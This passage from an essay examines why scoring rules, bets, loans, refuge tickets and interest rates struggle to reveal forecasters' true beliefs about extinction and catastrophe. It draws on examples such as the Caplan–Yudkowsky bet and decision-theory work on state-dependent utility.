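Thomas's argument depends on a contested view about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reaches a similar result under both main theories of how to reason from one's own existence. In its example, the Cold War had either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, and survivors should favour the safer possibility by 90 to 1 on either theory. *Against Anthropic Shadow* also concludes that simply using historical frequencies is probably fine, though its author worries about missing something because so many smart people accept the opposing argument.

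The incentive problem remains whether or not survivors can learn the risk from history without bias. The formula that Ćirković and colleagues use is the same as the payment-weight formula, with Q in place of a. A forecaster who believes that P is 50%, and who could collect her reward after only 10% of such catastrophes, therefore does best by reporting 1/11.

If humanity survives, Jill on Mars and Jack on Earth read the same track records and should reach the same conclusions. If it goes extinct, only Jill can give the pessimist credit for his forecast. A forecaster who cared about her reputation on Mars would therefore have a reason to be honest, one that her reputation on Earth can't give her.

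### Betting on near misses

*Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* proposes markets in events that come close to catastrophe. Its examples include a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, and accidents with nuclear or biological technology. People survive these events and see them repeatedly, so traders who expect too few of them can lose money, as can those who expect too many.

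Such a market gives feedback on how often near misses happen, but not on how likely one is to become a catastrophe. Dynomight's 1% figure for nuclear war came from multiplying two estimates: a 4% chance each year of a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis, and a 25% chance that such a crisis would escalate. A market in near misses can test the 4%. A second forecaster might agree on the 4% but give escalation only a 1% chance. Her yearly risk of war would be 25 times lower, yet both forecasters would make the same bets on near misses and earn the same returns. If their escalation forecasts were also scored, the optimist would again score better after every crisis that people survived.

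Even with hindsight, it is hard to estimate how likely a near miss was to end in disaster. *Nuclear war anthropics* quotes a podcast in which the host, Julia Galef, said she would have given many Cold War near misses about a 25% chance of ending in nuclear war. Each estimate seemed reasonable, but together they made the absence of a war very surprising. Ten independent crises with those odds would all end without war only about 6% of the time. Galef took this as a reason to doubt her estimates. Her guest, the philosopher Toby Ord, agreed that such estimates easily go wrong and said very little had been written about how to make them.

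Karger and colleagues likewise describe good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive". Near misses may even make people feel safer. Yudkowsky cites a 1962 study that found people on flood plains tended to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about.

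## Paying before the end: loans, bets and refuge tickets

Forecasters who are paid only if they survive do best by reporting a zero chance of catastrophe, but only if no money changes hands before the question resolves. An organiser can avoid this problem with an advance-payment bet, in which an optimist pays a pessimist now and the pessimist repays a larger sum if humanity is still here on an agreed date. The pessimist has the use of the money before any catastrophe, and the optimist will be alive to collect if there isn't one.

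The economist Garett Jones (Econlib, 2012) called such a contract an "uninsurance policy" because the seller receives the premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine. In practice it is a loan, which makes it hard to infer anyone's beliefs from it.

### The break-even belief

Suppose the pessimist receives x dollars now and owes y dollars after T years, both adjusted for inflation. Let p be her probability that a catastrophe cancels the debt, and let i be her real rate of discount, the yearly rate at which she trades future dollars for present ones. A dollar that she must pay in T years costs her 1 / (1 + i)^T dollars today, so she gains if

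x > (1 − p) × y / (1 + i)^T,

which rearranges to

p > 1 − x(1 + i)^T / y.

In a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish give an example. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year, and doesn't otherwise discount the future, breaks even if she borrows $10 now and owes $20 in a year, so she should borrow if she would owe less.

Accepting a bet shows only which side of the threshold her probability is on. Someone who puts the probability at 60% and someone who puts it at 99% would both accept the terms in the example. To learn her probability, the organiser has to offer her many sets of terms and find where she switches from yes to no.

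Even then he learns only the value of (1 − p) / (1 + i)^T, so a patient person who expects a catastrophe and an impatient person who doesn't can switch at the same terms. He might try to measure her impatience separately with a loan so short that extinction hardly matters, but this works only if she discounts the next month at the same yearly rate as the next decade.

### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

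In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan announced that he had paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in a bet on whether AI that humans don't control will end the world by 1 January 2030. If biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation. Caplan's heirs can collect if he has died, and Yudkowsky's main heir takes on the debt if the inheritance is worth more than $200.

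The bet runs for 13 years. If Yudkowsky discounts at 2% a year, the threshold is 1 − 100 × 1.02^13 / 200, or about 35%. At 5% it falls to about 6%, and at 5.5% it reaches zero, because money that earns 5.5% a year doubles in 13 years. Someone who could earn 5.5% would profit from Caplan's terms even if she were certain the world would survive.

Caplan recognized this and described the bet as primarily a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money without betting against Yudkowsky. He also said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect in any of those cases. For the same reason, p in the formula covers every catastrophe that would stop him from collecting, not only the AI catastrophe specified in the contract.

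The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, and answered that it put two prominent intellectuals' predictions on record. But Yudkowsky warned readers not to take his side of the bet as a strong statement of belief. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, and Yudkowsky wanted to use Caplan's luck to benefit the world.

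Yudkowsky once proposed a market in which a person who expects an early apocalypse receives an ounce of gold each year until her predicted date, then pays back two ounces a year. Robin Hanson replied that such contracts would just reproduce interest rates, which mix beliefs about the future with preferences about when to have money. Yudkowsky later added a note to his proposal saying that Hanson had shown why it wouldn't work.

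### Two bets with Greg Colbourn

Greg Colbourn, who supports the campaign group PauseAI, has since made two similar bets. In 2024, a sceptic gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, he must transfer €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024, to the sceptic or an organisation of the sceptic's choice. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030.

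The table gives the lowest probability of catastrophe at which each bet is profitable for the person who receives the money. The figure for Caplan's second bet is based on a four-year term, slightly longer than the real one.

| Bet | Years | Threshold at 2% | Threshold at 5% | Threshold at 10% | Discount rate at which the threshold is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13 | 35% | 6% | 0% | 5.5% |
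| The sceptic and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.7 | 46% | 40% | 29% | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 4 | 46% | 39% | 27% | 19% |

The shorter bets are better tests of belief because interest has less time to accumulate. At a discount rate of 2%, Yudkowsky needed to expect a yearly risk of about 3%, and Colbourn needed to expect about 14% in his bet with Caplan. Few people can earn 19% a year after inflation, so Colbourn's acceptance would be good evidence of a high p if he cared only about the money.

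When he made the 2024 bet, he thought he had about a 50% chance of never having to repay, which is enough to justify the bet at any positive discount rate. But he also expected his investments to more than double by the repayment date if humanity survived, and someone that confident would accept the terms even if p were zero.

Colbourn also wanted to show publicly that he took the danger seriously, and he thought money would do PauseAI far more good in 2024 than in 2028. For someone who discounts at 2% and gives extinction only a 20% chance, the €10,000 bet would cost about €4,900 in today's money. That person would still accept it if the publicity was worth more than that to them.

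Critics of the bet pointed out that an ordinary loan would have been cheaper. Colbourn said banks had turned him down because he had no stable income, but he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% a year. At that rate he would owe about €14,200 after 3.7 years, compared with €20,000 plus inflation under the bet. Someone who only wants to spend money before the end is better off taking the cheapest loan available, and the lender doesn't need to have an opinion about extinction.

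### Spending the money and paying it back

The formula assumes that an extra dollar today is worth a full dollar to the pessimist. It is worth less if she already has enough money for everything she wants to do in the next few years. If it is worth only 50 cents to her, the threshold for the 2017 bet rises from 35% to 68% at a 2% discount rate.

In announcing his second bet, Caplan says he has never met an "AI doomer" who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30% thinks she will probably have to live with her debts. She could reasonably turn down Caplan's terms, and even at 60% she may not want to accept a 40% chance of bankruptcy for a few expensive holidays.

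People seem to plan differently when they expect to die sooner. Chow and his co-authors cite research from Malawi, where a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy and people responded by saving more and spending more on education. In another study, people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But those people faced a specific threat to their own lives, and cutting back on saving is a much smaller step than taking on debt.

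Suppose the pessimist does accept, but wants to be sure she can repay. If her savings earn 2% after inflation, she must set aside about $155 today to have $200 in 13 years. Caplan's $100 covers part of that, and she adds the other $55 herself. If the world ends, she has had $55 less to spend beforehand, and if it survives, all the savings go to Caplan. She is $55 worse off in today's money either way, so her loss doesn't depend on p.

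She therefore gains only by spending money that she might later owe, which worries the lender. A participant in the discussion *Betting on bad futures* argued that nobody should lend to someone who expects the world to end, because she will have spent everything by the repayment date. Another replied that she could still work to pay off the debt, though she might go bankrupt first. Jones also thought the hard part was proving one's trustworthiness. For a dollar paid today, he suggested a repayment of $2 after twelve years if the pessimist could offer collateral, and perhaps $4 if she couldn't. At a 2% discount rate, the higher repayment raises the probability of the world ending above which she gains from 37% to 68%, so a person who believes 50% would gain from the loan only if she had collateral.

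Collateral often just locks up money that the borrower could have spent. A house is a partial exception, as a commenter on Jones's post noted, because she can live in it while spending the loan. This helps only homeowners, who can usually get a mortgage anyway. Colbourn considered pledging his house for further bets, but had heard that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable.

The risk of default also affects what we can infer about the lender. The sceptic in the €10,000 bet expected stocks to return 5% a year after inflation, so he needed at least a 60% chance of repayment. He expected to realise about 90% of the potential benefit. If he had thought Colbourn 90% likely to pay in a surviving world, he could have accepted the bet even with a 33% chance of extinction. He actually put the risk of extinction at about one in ten million per year, which nobody could have inferred from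 the terms of the bet.

The borrower may doubt that she will have to repay. If she thinks there is a 35% chance that the lender will forget or that she will get away without paying, she can accept the 2017 terms at a 2% discount rate even if she sees no chance of extinction. The same is true if she has a 35% chance of dying within 13 years and doesn't care what her heirs owe. The bets include clauses about heirs to prevent this, but the clauses give her a reason to be honest only if she minds leaving the debt behind.

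### Small risks disappear into the interest rate

Advance payment works worst for the small probabilities that many forecasters give for extinction. To break even, the pessimist must pay back 1 / (1 − p) times what an ordinary loan would cost. Over 13 years, that adds the following to the yearly interest rate:

| Probability of extinction within 13 years | Extra interest per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 percentage points |
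| 10% | 0.8 percentage points |
| 50% | 5.5 percentage points |

The organiser would need to know a person's discount rate to within a few hundredths of a percentage point to tell whether she puts the probability at 1% or zero. He can't know it that precisely, since people seldom know their own discount rates.

A bet at longer odds on a narrower event can depend much less on the discount rate than Caplan's bet does. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 announcement said that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligent AI that didn't share human values and the world survived. If this happened after 20 years, Yudkowsky would break even at a probability of 1.5% with a 2% discount rate, or 2.7% with a 5% rate. But the bet doesn't distinguish between someone who takes Yudkowsky's side because he expects such an AI to kill everyone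 and someone who takes it because he expects nobody to build one.

### Tickets to a refuge

An organiser could offer the pessimist something that would become more valuable to her as the catastrophe approached, instead of money. In *Refuge Markets*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests selling places in a shelter. The shelter might be hidden in a mine, with years of food and power, and hold forty expert hunter-gatherers or farmers, ten technicians and thirty amateurs. It would open every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket would give its holder one of the amateur places for a given period, and people could trade tickets years ahead.

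Hanson would pair each refuge with a holiday resort and sell tickets to both that are valid only if some event happens, such as the United States and Russia breaking off diplomatic relations. Both tickets become more valuable as that event becomes more likely, but the refuge ticket's value also rises with the chance that a disaster follows. Comparing the two prices should therefore separate the chance of the event from the danger it would bring.

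Suppose a resort stay is worth $1,000 to a buyer and a refuge stay is worth $200 as accommodation. She thinks the diplomatic break has a 2% chance of happening, and that if it does, there is a 0.1% chance of a disaster during her stay. The refuge would raise her chance of surviving that disaster by 50 percentage points, and she values her survival at $5 million. She would pay 2% of $1,000, or $20, for the conditional resort ticket. For the refuge ticket she would pay 2% of ($200 + 0.001 × 0.5 × $5,000,000), or $54.

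From prices of $20 and $54, an observer can work out that the protection is worth $2,500 to the buyer if the break happens, but he can't infer the chance of disaster without knowing how much she values survival and how well she thinks the refuge works. Another buyer who valued her survival at $1 million and put the chance of disaster at 0.5% would pay the same prices. With only thirty amateur places, a few rich and frightened people could set the price for everybody.

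Refuge tickets solve part of the payment problem. A trader who never intends to enter the refuge can profit by selling her ticket when others become worried, and a resident benefits by surviving the disaster she feared. But the trader can profit this way only if there is a warning period in which to sell, and the resident benefits only if the refuge withstands the disaster. If a catastrophe would also kill everyone inside, a ticket offers no protection against it, so a higher risk of it doesn't raise the ticket's price. Ticket prices could therefore reveal fears of a disaster that kills nearly everyone, but not fears of human extinction.

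Hanson suggests refuges with different levels of protection, so that ticket prices would indicate how large a disaster traders expected. He acknowledges that the project would need a subsidy because ticket sales wouldn't cover its costs. A commenter objected that if the United States and Russia were about to break off relations, those in power would confiscate the tickets. Traders who expected this would pay less for tickets in the emergencies the market is supposed to measure.

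### Reading extinction beliefs from interest rates

Governments already borrow for decades at a time, so a researcher might look for fears of extinction in the bond market. If investors expect humanity to end, they have less reason to save, and borrowers must offer higher interest to attract them. Chow and his co-authors start from a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the risk of death, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how much people want to keep consumption steady over time. With σ at 1, growth at 2% and ordinary impatience at 1%, the interest rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to about 8%.

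The 30-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and his co-authors concluded that investors didn't expect AI to cause extinction or explosive growth in the coming decades, or else the market was badly wrong.

Their argument combines extinction and explosive growth because both raise interest rates, since people who expect to die or become much richer soon have little reason to save. In their model, one set of forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI raises the 30-year real rate from 2.8% to 5.9%, assuming a 15% chance that the AI causes extinction. Changing that chance from 0% to 100% moves the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, so even with a perfectly measured rate, we could hardly tell whether investors expected riches or death. In the model in Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), "doom" and a "bliss" in which nobody lacks anything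 have identical effects on asset prices.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, identify cases in which interest rates could distinguish expected extinction from expected growth. For example, if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, growth that enriches everybody equally doesn't reduce their wish to save, but the prospect of extinction does. A high rate would then suggest that people expect extinction, but a researcher could conclude this only if sure that people had such preferences.

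Low interest rates are ambiguous too. People save more when their future income is less certain, which lowers rates. The threat of a disaster that leaves survivors can also lower rates, since survivors would need their savings. If investors feared both a severe war and human extinction, the two effects could offset each other and leave rates unchanged.

The argument also assumes that people who foresee extinction can profit by moving the market. They can bet that interest rates will rise, but they make money only if other investors become worried while there is still time to spend it. Chow and his co-authors concede that an overnight catastrophe would defeat this trade, but reply that it wouldn't affect someone who borrowed at today's rate and spent the money. That is true, but one person's borrowing hardly moves the market for US government debt. Professional investors have little reason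 to join in, because they would lose their clients' money if they were wrong and wouldn't have a career left to benefit if they were right.

Later work has made the signal harder to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, with the declines concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. In a simple version of the paper's model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 percentage points.

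It would be strange if faster progress in AI had convinced investors that both doom and bliss were less likely. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI might enrich people who save much of their income, and their extra savings would push interest rates down. It might also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Other effects could push rates up without any fear of extinction. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models households that compete to save because wealth will determine how much AI labour they control, and finds that this competition raises interest rates before the AI arrives.

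Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the long-run real interest rate in the United States, which many estimates put about one percentage point higher than in 2020. Each of four estimates of this rate fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points around AI releases. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise since 2020, and news about monetary policy explained none of it, so they call the increase a puzzle. A 0.1% yearly risk of extinction would add only about 0.1 points to the rate, a tenth of the increase.

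## When the forecaster has a personal stake in the outcome

Extinction makes a reward worthless, but smaller events also change how much a forecaster values money. A war might destroy her savings and leave her desperate for cash, or it might empty the shops so that cash buys very little. When her utility is state-dependent in this way, the forecast she reports under a proper scoring rule reflects both her beliefs and how much she would value money in each outcome.

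### How a stake moves the report

For small rewards, the payment weight a is the value to the forecaster of an extra dollar (her marginal utility of money) if the event happens, divided by its value to her if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes war has a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. If money is worth half as much to her in war as in peace, she does best by reporting odds of 1 to 8, or about 11%. If it is worth three times as much, she does best by reporting odds of 3 to 4, or about 43%.

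A forecaster with ordinary tastes can have a weight of 3. Suppose she has $90,000, a war would leave her with $30,000, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth. An extra dollar is then worth three times as much to her after a war, when she has a third as much money. By reporting a high probability of war, she gets more of her reward in the outcome where she will be poor. Economists call this "hedging", and it works like insurance.

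An organiser who sees only the reports can't undo the effect. Two forecasters who both report 20% might believe 33% and 8%, if their payment weights are 0.5 and 3. Averaging many reports helps only if the forecasters' stakes happen to balance. If a war would make nearly everyone in a country poorer, nearly all its forecasters have a reason to shift their reports in the same direction.

Experts often have the largest stakes. For example, an engineer with shares in a fusion company and the owner of a coal-fired power station might both have logarithmic utility and believe there is a 30% chance of commercial fusion power by 2050. If success would make the engineer ten times richer than failure would, her best report is about 4%. If success would leave the owner with a fifth of his wealth, his best report is about 68%. The scoring rule gives the engineer a reason to understate the chance of success,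 although someone who knew about her shares might expect her to exaggerate it.

### Smaller payments leave the stake in place

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that an organiser can ignore the shape of an expert's utility function if the payments are small enough. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, find that small payments are not enough once the analysis includes everything else that affects the expert's fortune. They find that her fortune, apart from the payments, must also be independent of the event.

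The forecaster with $90,000 does not meet that condition. If the organiser cuts her maximum reward from $100 to one cent, her best report is still about 43%, because even a fraction of a cent is worth three times as much to her after a war as it would be without one.

In 1988, Kadane and Winkler extended the analysis to three ways of eliciting a probability, and Kadane and colleagues give the same results in their later chapter. In the lottery method, the organiser looks for the probability at which the forecaster would be equally happy with a lottery for a prize or with winning the same prize if war breaks out. In the promissory note method, she names her price for a note that pays a fixed sum if war breaks out. The third method is a scoring rule. The results below are for a forecaster whose utility isn't linear in money.

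| Method | If she has no other stake in the event | If she has another stake |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Reveals her belief | Can give a different number |
| Scoring rule | Reveals her belief only as payments approach zero | Can give a different number |
| Promissory note | Reveals her belief only as payments approach zero | Can give a different number |

Kadane and colleagues report particularly extreme results for an example with a market at equilibrium. A simple case suggests why a market can distort a forecaster's reports so much. A forecaster with logarithmic utility and $1,000 believes that war has a 60% chance, and she can buy contracts at 30 cents each that pay $1 if war breaks out. She does best by spending about $429 on them, which leaves her with $2,000 in war and $571 in peace. An extra dollar is then worth only 0.29 times as much to her in war as in peace, so the odds she reports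 to the organiser fall from 3:2 to about 3:7, which is a probability of 30%, the same as the market price.

A forecaster who believed that war had a 10% chance would sell contracts at the market price of 30%, and then she too would report 30%. When rewards are small, the organiser learns nothing beyond the market price.

### Choices that fit several beliefs

Studying more of a forecaster's choices may not be enough to separate their beliefs from their needs. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if someone's choices satisfy certain conditions, they can be described as those of a person with one probability for each event and one utility function. Although this result appears to show that bets reveal beliefs, *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) examines why they may not.

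Baccelli develops a case that Robert Aumann put to Savage in private letters. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's version, she wants to know how likely Mr Smith thinks the operation is to succeed, since he may be a surgeon, and she asks a decision theorist to find out from his bets. Baccelli considers four ways her death might change Mr Smith's attitude to money. In the second, Mr Smith believes the operation has a one in three chance of failing, and in the others an even chance.

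| How Mr Smith would react to her death | What his bets suggest |
|---|---|
| He becomes more cautious with money | His ranking of events depends on the size of the prize |
| He gives up worldly things and prefers less money to more | Her death is less likely than something impossible |
| He is so devastated that no prize matters to him | Her death has a 0% chance |
| He enjoys everything half as much | Her death has a 33% chance |

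The first two reactions show up in the forecaster's choices. Suppose the cautious Mr Smith would value a prize at its square root if his wife died and at its full amount if she lived. He can choose to receive $100 if she dies, which he thinks has a 50% chance, or if another event happens, which he thinks has a 10% chance and which can happen only if she lives. The first bet is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and the second 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he chooses the less likely event. With a $9 prize the values are 1.5 and 0.9, so he chooses the more likely one. An observer who saw both choices would know that something besides his beliefs had influenced them.

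The last two reactions satisfy all of Savage's conditions, so the decision theorist can't detect them by checking those conditions. Suppose one man thinks his wife has a 50% chance of dying and would enjoy money half as much if she died. Another thinks his wife has a 33% chance of dying and would enjoy money just as much either way. Both men give a payoff if she dies half the weight of the same payoff if she lives, so they make the same choice between every pair of bets, at any stakes.

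This is an instance of a general reweighting rule. We can assign any positive number to each outcome, multiply the outcome's probability by that number, and divide the utility in that outcome by the same number. After we rescale the probabilities to add up to 100%, the products of probability and utility keep their proportions, so no choice changes. Baccelli concludes that, even under Savage's conditions, only one inference about beliefs is safe. If someone's bets show that he cares which prize he gets when an event happens, he must give that event a probability above zero.

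Savage's theorem singles out one probability, but only by assuming that a given prize is worth the same in every outcome. The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 that this probability depends on which prizes we treat as constant in value, using currencies as an example.

Suppose a forecaster thinks war and peace are equally likely, but values $1 in war only as much as 25 cents in peace. Her dollar bets then imply a 20% chance of war. If a dollar buys 100 yen in peace but only 50 in war, a prize of 100 yen is worth $1 in peace and $2 in war, and her yen bets imply a 33% chance. If a tin of food costs $1 in peace and $5 in war, her bets for food imply a 56% chance.

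| Prize | Worth in peace | Worth in war | Probability of war that her bets suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar | $1 | $1 | 20% |
| 100 yen | $1 | $2 | 33% |
| A tin of food | $1 | $5 | 56% |

Her beliefs are the same in every row, and her choices are consistent as long as she can trade at those prices. An organiser who pays in dollars may assume that the dollar is the unit with constant value, but her bets don't show that he is right. At most one of the three probabilities is her belief, and perhaps none is.

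Savage's answer was to describe the prizes more fully. Mr Smith would be choosing between "$50 and the operation has failed" and "$50 and the operation has succeeded", which are different prizes and can have different values. But Savage's method requires preferences over every way of assigning prizes to outcomes. Mr Smith would therefore have to evaluate a bet that pays "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has failed. Baccelli also objects that this approach rules out by definition any case where the outcome changes the value of a prize.

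*A penny for your thoughts*, a survey of methods for eliciting beliefs by Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), cites a 1995 paper by Edi Karni and Zvi Safra, *The impossibility of experimental elicitation of subjective probabilities*. Elicitation is indeed impossible if the organiser sees only the forecaster's choices between rewards and knows nothing about how the rewards' value to her depends on the outcome. The organiser has to assume something about her utility or gather another kind of evidence.

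### What people do in experiments

A forecaster who could gain by misreporting may not notice or care. With a Brier payment scaled up to $100, the forecaster who believes 20% and whose payment weight is 3 loses the equivalent of about $7 in peacetime money by reporting honestly, which may be too little to justify working out the most profitable misreport.

Armantier and Treich studied financial stakes in the event, larger scoring-rule payments, and the chance to hedge a prediction by taking some other action. Larger payments can distort reports even without an outside stake. If a forecaster has logarithmic utility and believes an event has a 20% chance, her best report is 20.1% when the maximum Brier payment is a hundredth of her wealth, and about 25% when it equals her wealth. Their results led Armantier and Treich to doubt that proper scoring rules can recover honest beliefs in general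 economic settings.

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) studied a narrower problem in experiments that pay people for both their decisions and their predictions. A player who cooperates with a stranger loses money if the stranger cheats. If she is also paid for predicting what the stranger will do, she can hedge by predicting cheating, which would recover some of the loss. Blanco and colleagues used a design that in theory prevents hedging, and tested whether hedging mattered in practice.

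"Belief Elicitation in Experiments: Is There a Hedging Problem?" (Blanco et al., 2010) tested whether participants hedge, meaning that they misreport their beliefs to insure against losses from their other decisions in the experiment. It concluded that hedging wasn't a major problem unless the opportunities for it were very prominent. When participants could easily see how to hedge and had strong incentives to do so, many did. Some also expected others to hedge and changed their own decisions in response.

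This helps laboratory experimenters, who can keep the opportunity to hedge obscure. They can also toss a coin to choose whether to pay for the decision or the prediction, so that participants can't use one to insure the other. A forecasting organiser can't do this with a war, because the war will affect the forecaster's savings whether or not he pays for her forecast. She may also have decades to notice that her forecast can serve as insurance, although a small prize would insure very little.

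### Paying in lottery tickets

Instead of paying the forecaster money directly, the organiser can give her a chance to win a fixed prize. If she reports a 20% chance of war under the Brier rule, she gets a 36% chance of winning $8 if war breaks out and a 96% chance if it doesn't. She can only win $8 or nothing, so how she values other sums no longer matters. In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy traces the idea to Savage and to C. Smith in 1961.

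The method assumes that she combines her own uncertainty about war with the lottery's stated odds as if they were the same kind of probability. Healy calls the general experimental evidence for this "pretty negative", but notes that it looks better for scoring rules.

He also shows how to avoid the assumption. The organiser gives her a list of 100 rows, each with a choice between two options:

- $8 if war breaks out
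- $8 with a stated chance, which rises from 1% in the first row to 100% in the last

He then draws one row at random and gives her the option she chose there. She has no reason to lie on any row, since a lie could only get her the option she likes less. If money is worth the same to her in war and peace and she thinks the probability is 20%, she switches from the first option to the second at about row 20.

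Suppose $8 is worth three times as much to her in war. Measured in peacetime prizes, the bet on war is worth 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. A lottery with chance k can pay in war or in peace, so it is worth k × (0.2 × 3 + 0.8), or 1.4k. The lottery is worth 0.588 at 42% and 0.602 at 43%, so she switches at row 43 even though she answered every row honestly. The list removes the effect of risk aversion but not the effect of the payment weight.

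Healy's slides say that a person believes an event has probability p if they are indifferent between receiving $x if the event occurs and receiving $x with probability p. By that definition, the forecaster "believes" that war has a 43% chance. The definition is harmless in a laboratory where the event is another participant's answer to a quiz, but it assumes that money is worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event occurs, which is false here.

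Another method Healy lists is to estimate a person's attitude to risk and correct her reports for it. This can't reveal a stake in a particular event. An organiser could learn from her choices about coin tosses that she dislikes risk, but not what a war would do to her savings.

If the war affects only her wealth, a very large prize can help by making the difference in wealth less important. The forecaster with $90,000 in peace and $30,000 in war would switch at about 43% for an $8 prize, 26% for a $1 million prize and 22% for a $1 billion prize. De Finetti advised keeping payments small, but here the organiser would need enormous ones. Even then, the correction works only if a dollar is as useful in war as in peace to someone with the same wealth. Jaffray and Karni addressed the problem of hidden initial wealth in a 1999 paper, but knowing her wealth is not enough if the war leaves little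 in the shops to buy.

### Evidence beyond bets

Karni's *Elicitation of Subjective Probabilities When Preferences Are State-Dependent* (1999) presents an experimental design for people whose preferences depend on the outcome but who otherwise follow expected utility theory. Baccelli describes it as a partial investigation of the problem for scoring rules. Because of the reweighting rule, any such design has to restrict the utility function or use information that ordinary bets don't contain.

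One source of such information is what the forecaster would prefer if she had different beliefs. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, require a person's actual preferences to be consistent with her preferences under a hypothetical set of probabilities. For example, the organiser could ask the forecaster how much money in peace would be as good as $100 in war if the two were equally likely. If she says $300, he infers that her payment weight is 3. Her real bets imply odds of 3 to 4 on war, so he divides by 3 and gets odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability.

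*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) finds that this system depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer. A related system by Karni and Schmeidler guarantees one. In that system, people compare lotteries over combinations such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded", with the probability of each combination stated. Mr Smith can answer without consulting his own beliefs about the operation, so his answers show how much he would value money in each outcome.

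But nobody can give him the lottery he says he prefers. One lottery may give the operation a 90% chance of success and another a 30% chance, and he can't choose which of those to believe. Baccelli acknowledges this and argues that any complete solution to the problem must use preferences that go beyond choices.

That takes away most of the reason for using a scoring rule, though it may satisfy a philosopher who wants to know what beliefs are. The organiser offered money so that he wouldn't have to trust the forecaster's word. If he trusts her to report honestly how she would feel about $300 in an imaginary situation, he could just ask her how likely she thinks war is.

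Robin Hanson's insurance game avoids hypothetical questions, but forecasters must play it before they learn anything relevant to the question. For a question about war in the next fifty years, the organiser would have to find experts who hadn't started thinking about it yet. If the forecasters reason as perfect Bayesians and reach an equilibrium, they afterwards treat lottery tickets as if the prize were worth the same in every outcome and they had all started from a known common prior. A scoring rule that pays in tickets then reveals what each forecaster would believe if she had updated that prior on her own information, which may differ from what she actually believes.

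Another approach tries to infer people's beliefs and values from what they do to change the outcome. Baccelli discusses an example from the economist Jacques Drèze in which someone wants to learn what an archer believes about his own aim. If the archer gets $100 for missing, he may miss on purpose. Such actions normally make beliefs harder to measure, but some researchers treat them as evidence. The method requires someone who can affect the event, so it doesn't work for Mr Smith, who can't affect his wife's operation.

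### When no prize matters

A catastrophe with survivors can lower the payment weight, because the forecaster may die, and also raise it, because she may be poorer if she lives. Suppose it would kill half of humanity and leave the survivors with a third of their wealth. A forecaster with logarithmic utility would have a 50% chance of living to collect her reward, but would value it three times as much, so her payment weight is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If she thinks the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, her best report is about 14%. If the reward were worth no more to her after the catastrophe, the weight would be 0.5 and her best report about 5%. An organiser who didn't know how poor she expected to be couldn't tell whether she was overstating or understating the risk.

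A forecaster betting on extinction is in the same position as the devastated Mr Smith. No prize matters to her if extinction happens, so she bets like someone who thinks it can't. With Healy's list, she prefers the lottery to "$8 if humanity is extinct" in every row, even when the lottery offers only a 1% chance of winning. A larger prize doesn't help, because $1 billion after extinction is as worthless to her as $8. The insurance game fails for the same reason, because trading can't make a ticket valuable when its prize is worthless.

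Hypothetical questions can reveal slightly more. Baccelli distinguishes "cognitively null" events, which a person thinks have no chance of happening, from "conatively null" ones, after which she wouldn't care what she received. The organiser could ask the forecaster whether she would rather have $1,000 or nothing if extinction were certain. If she is indifferent, he knows that her report of zero may have nothing to do with her beliefs. He still can't recover her probability, because her choices would be the same at any probability below 100%.

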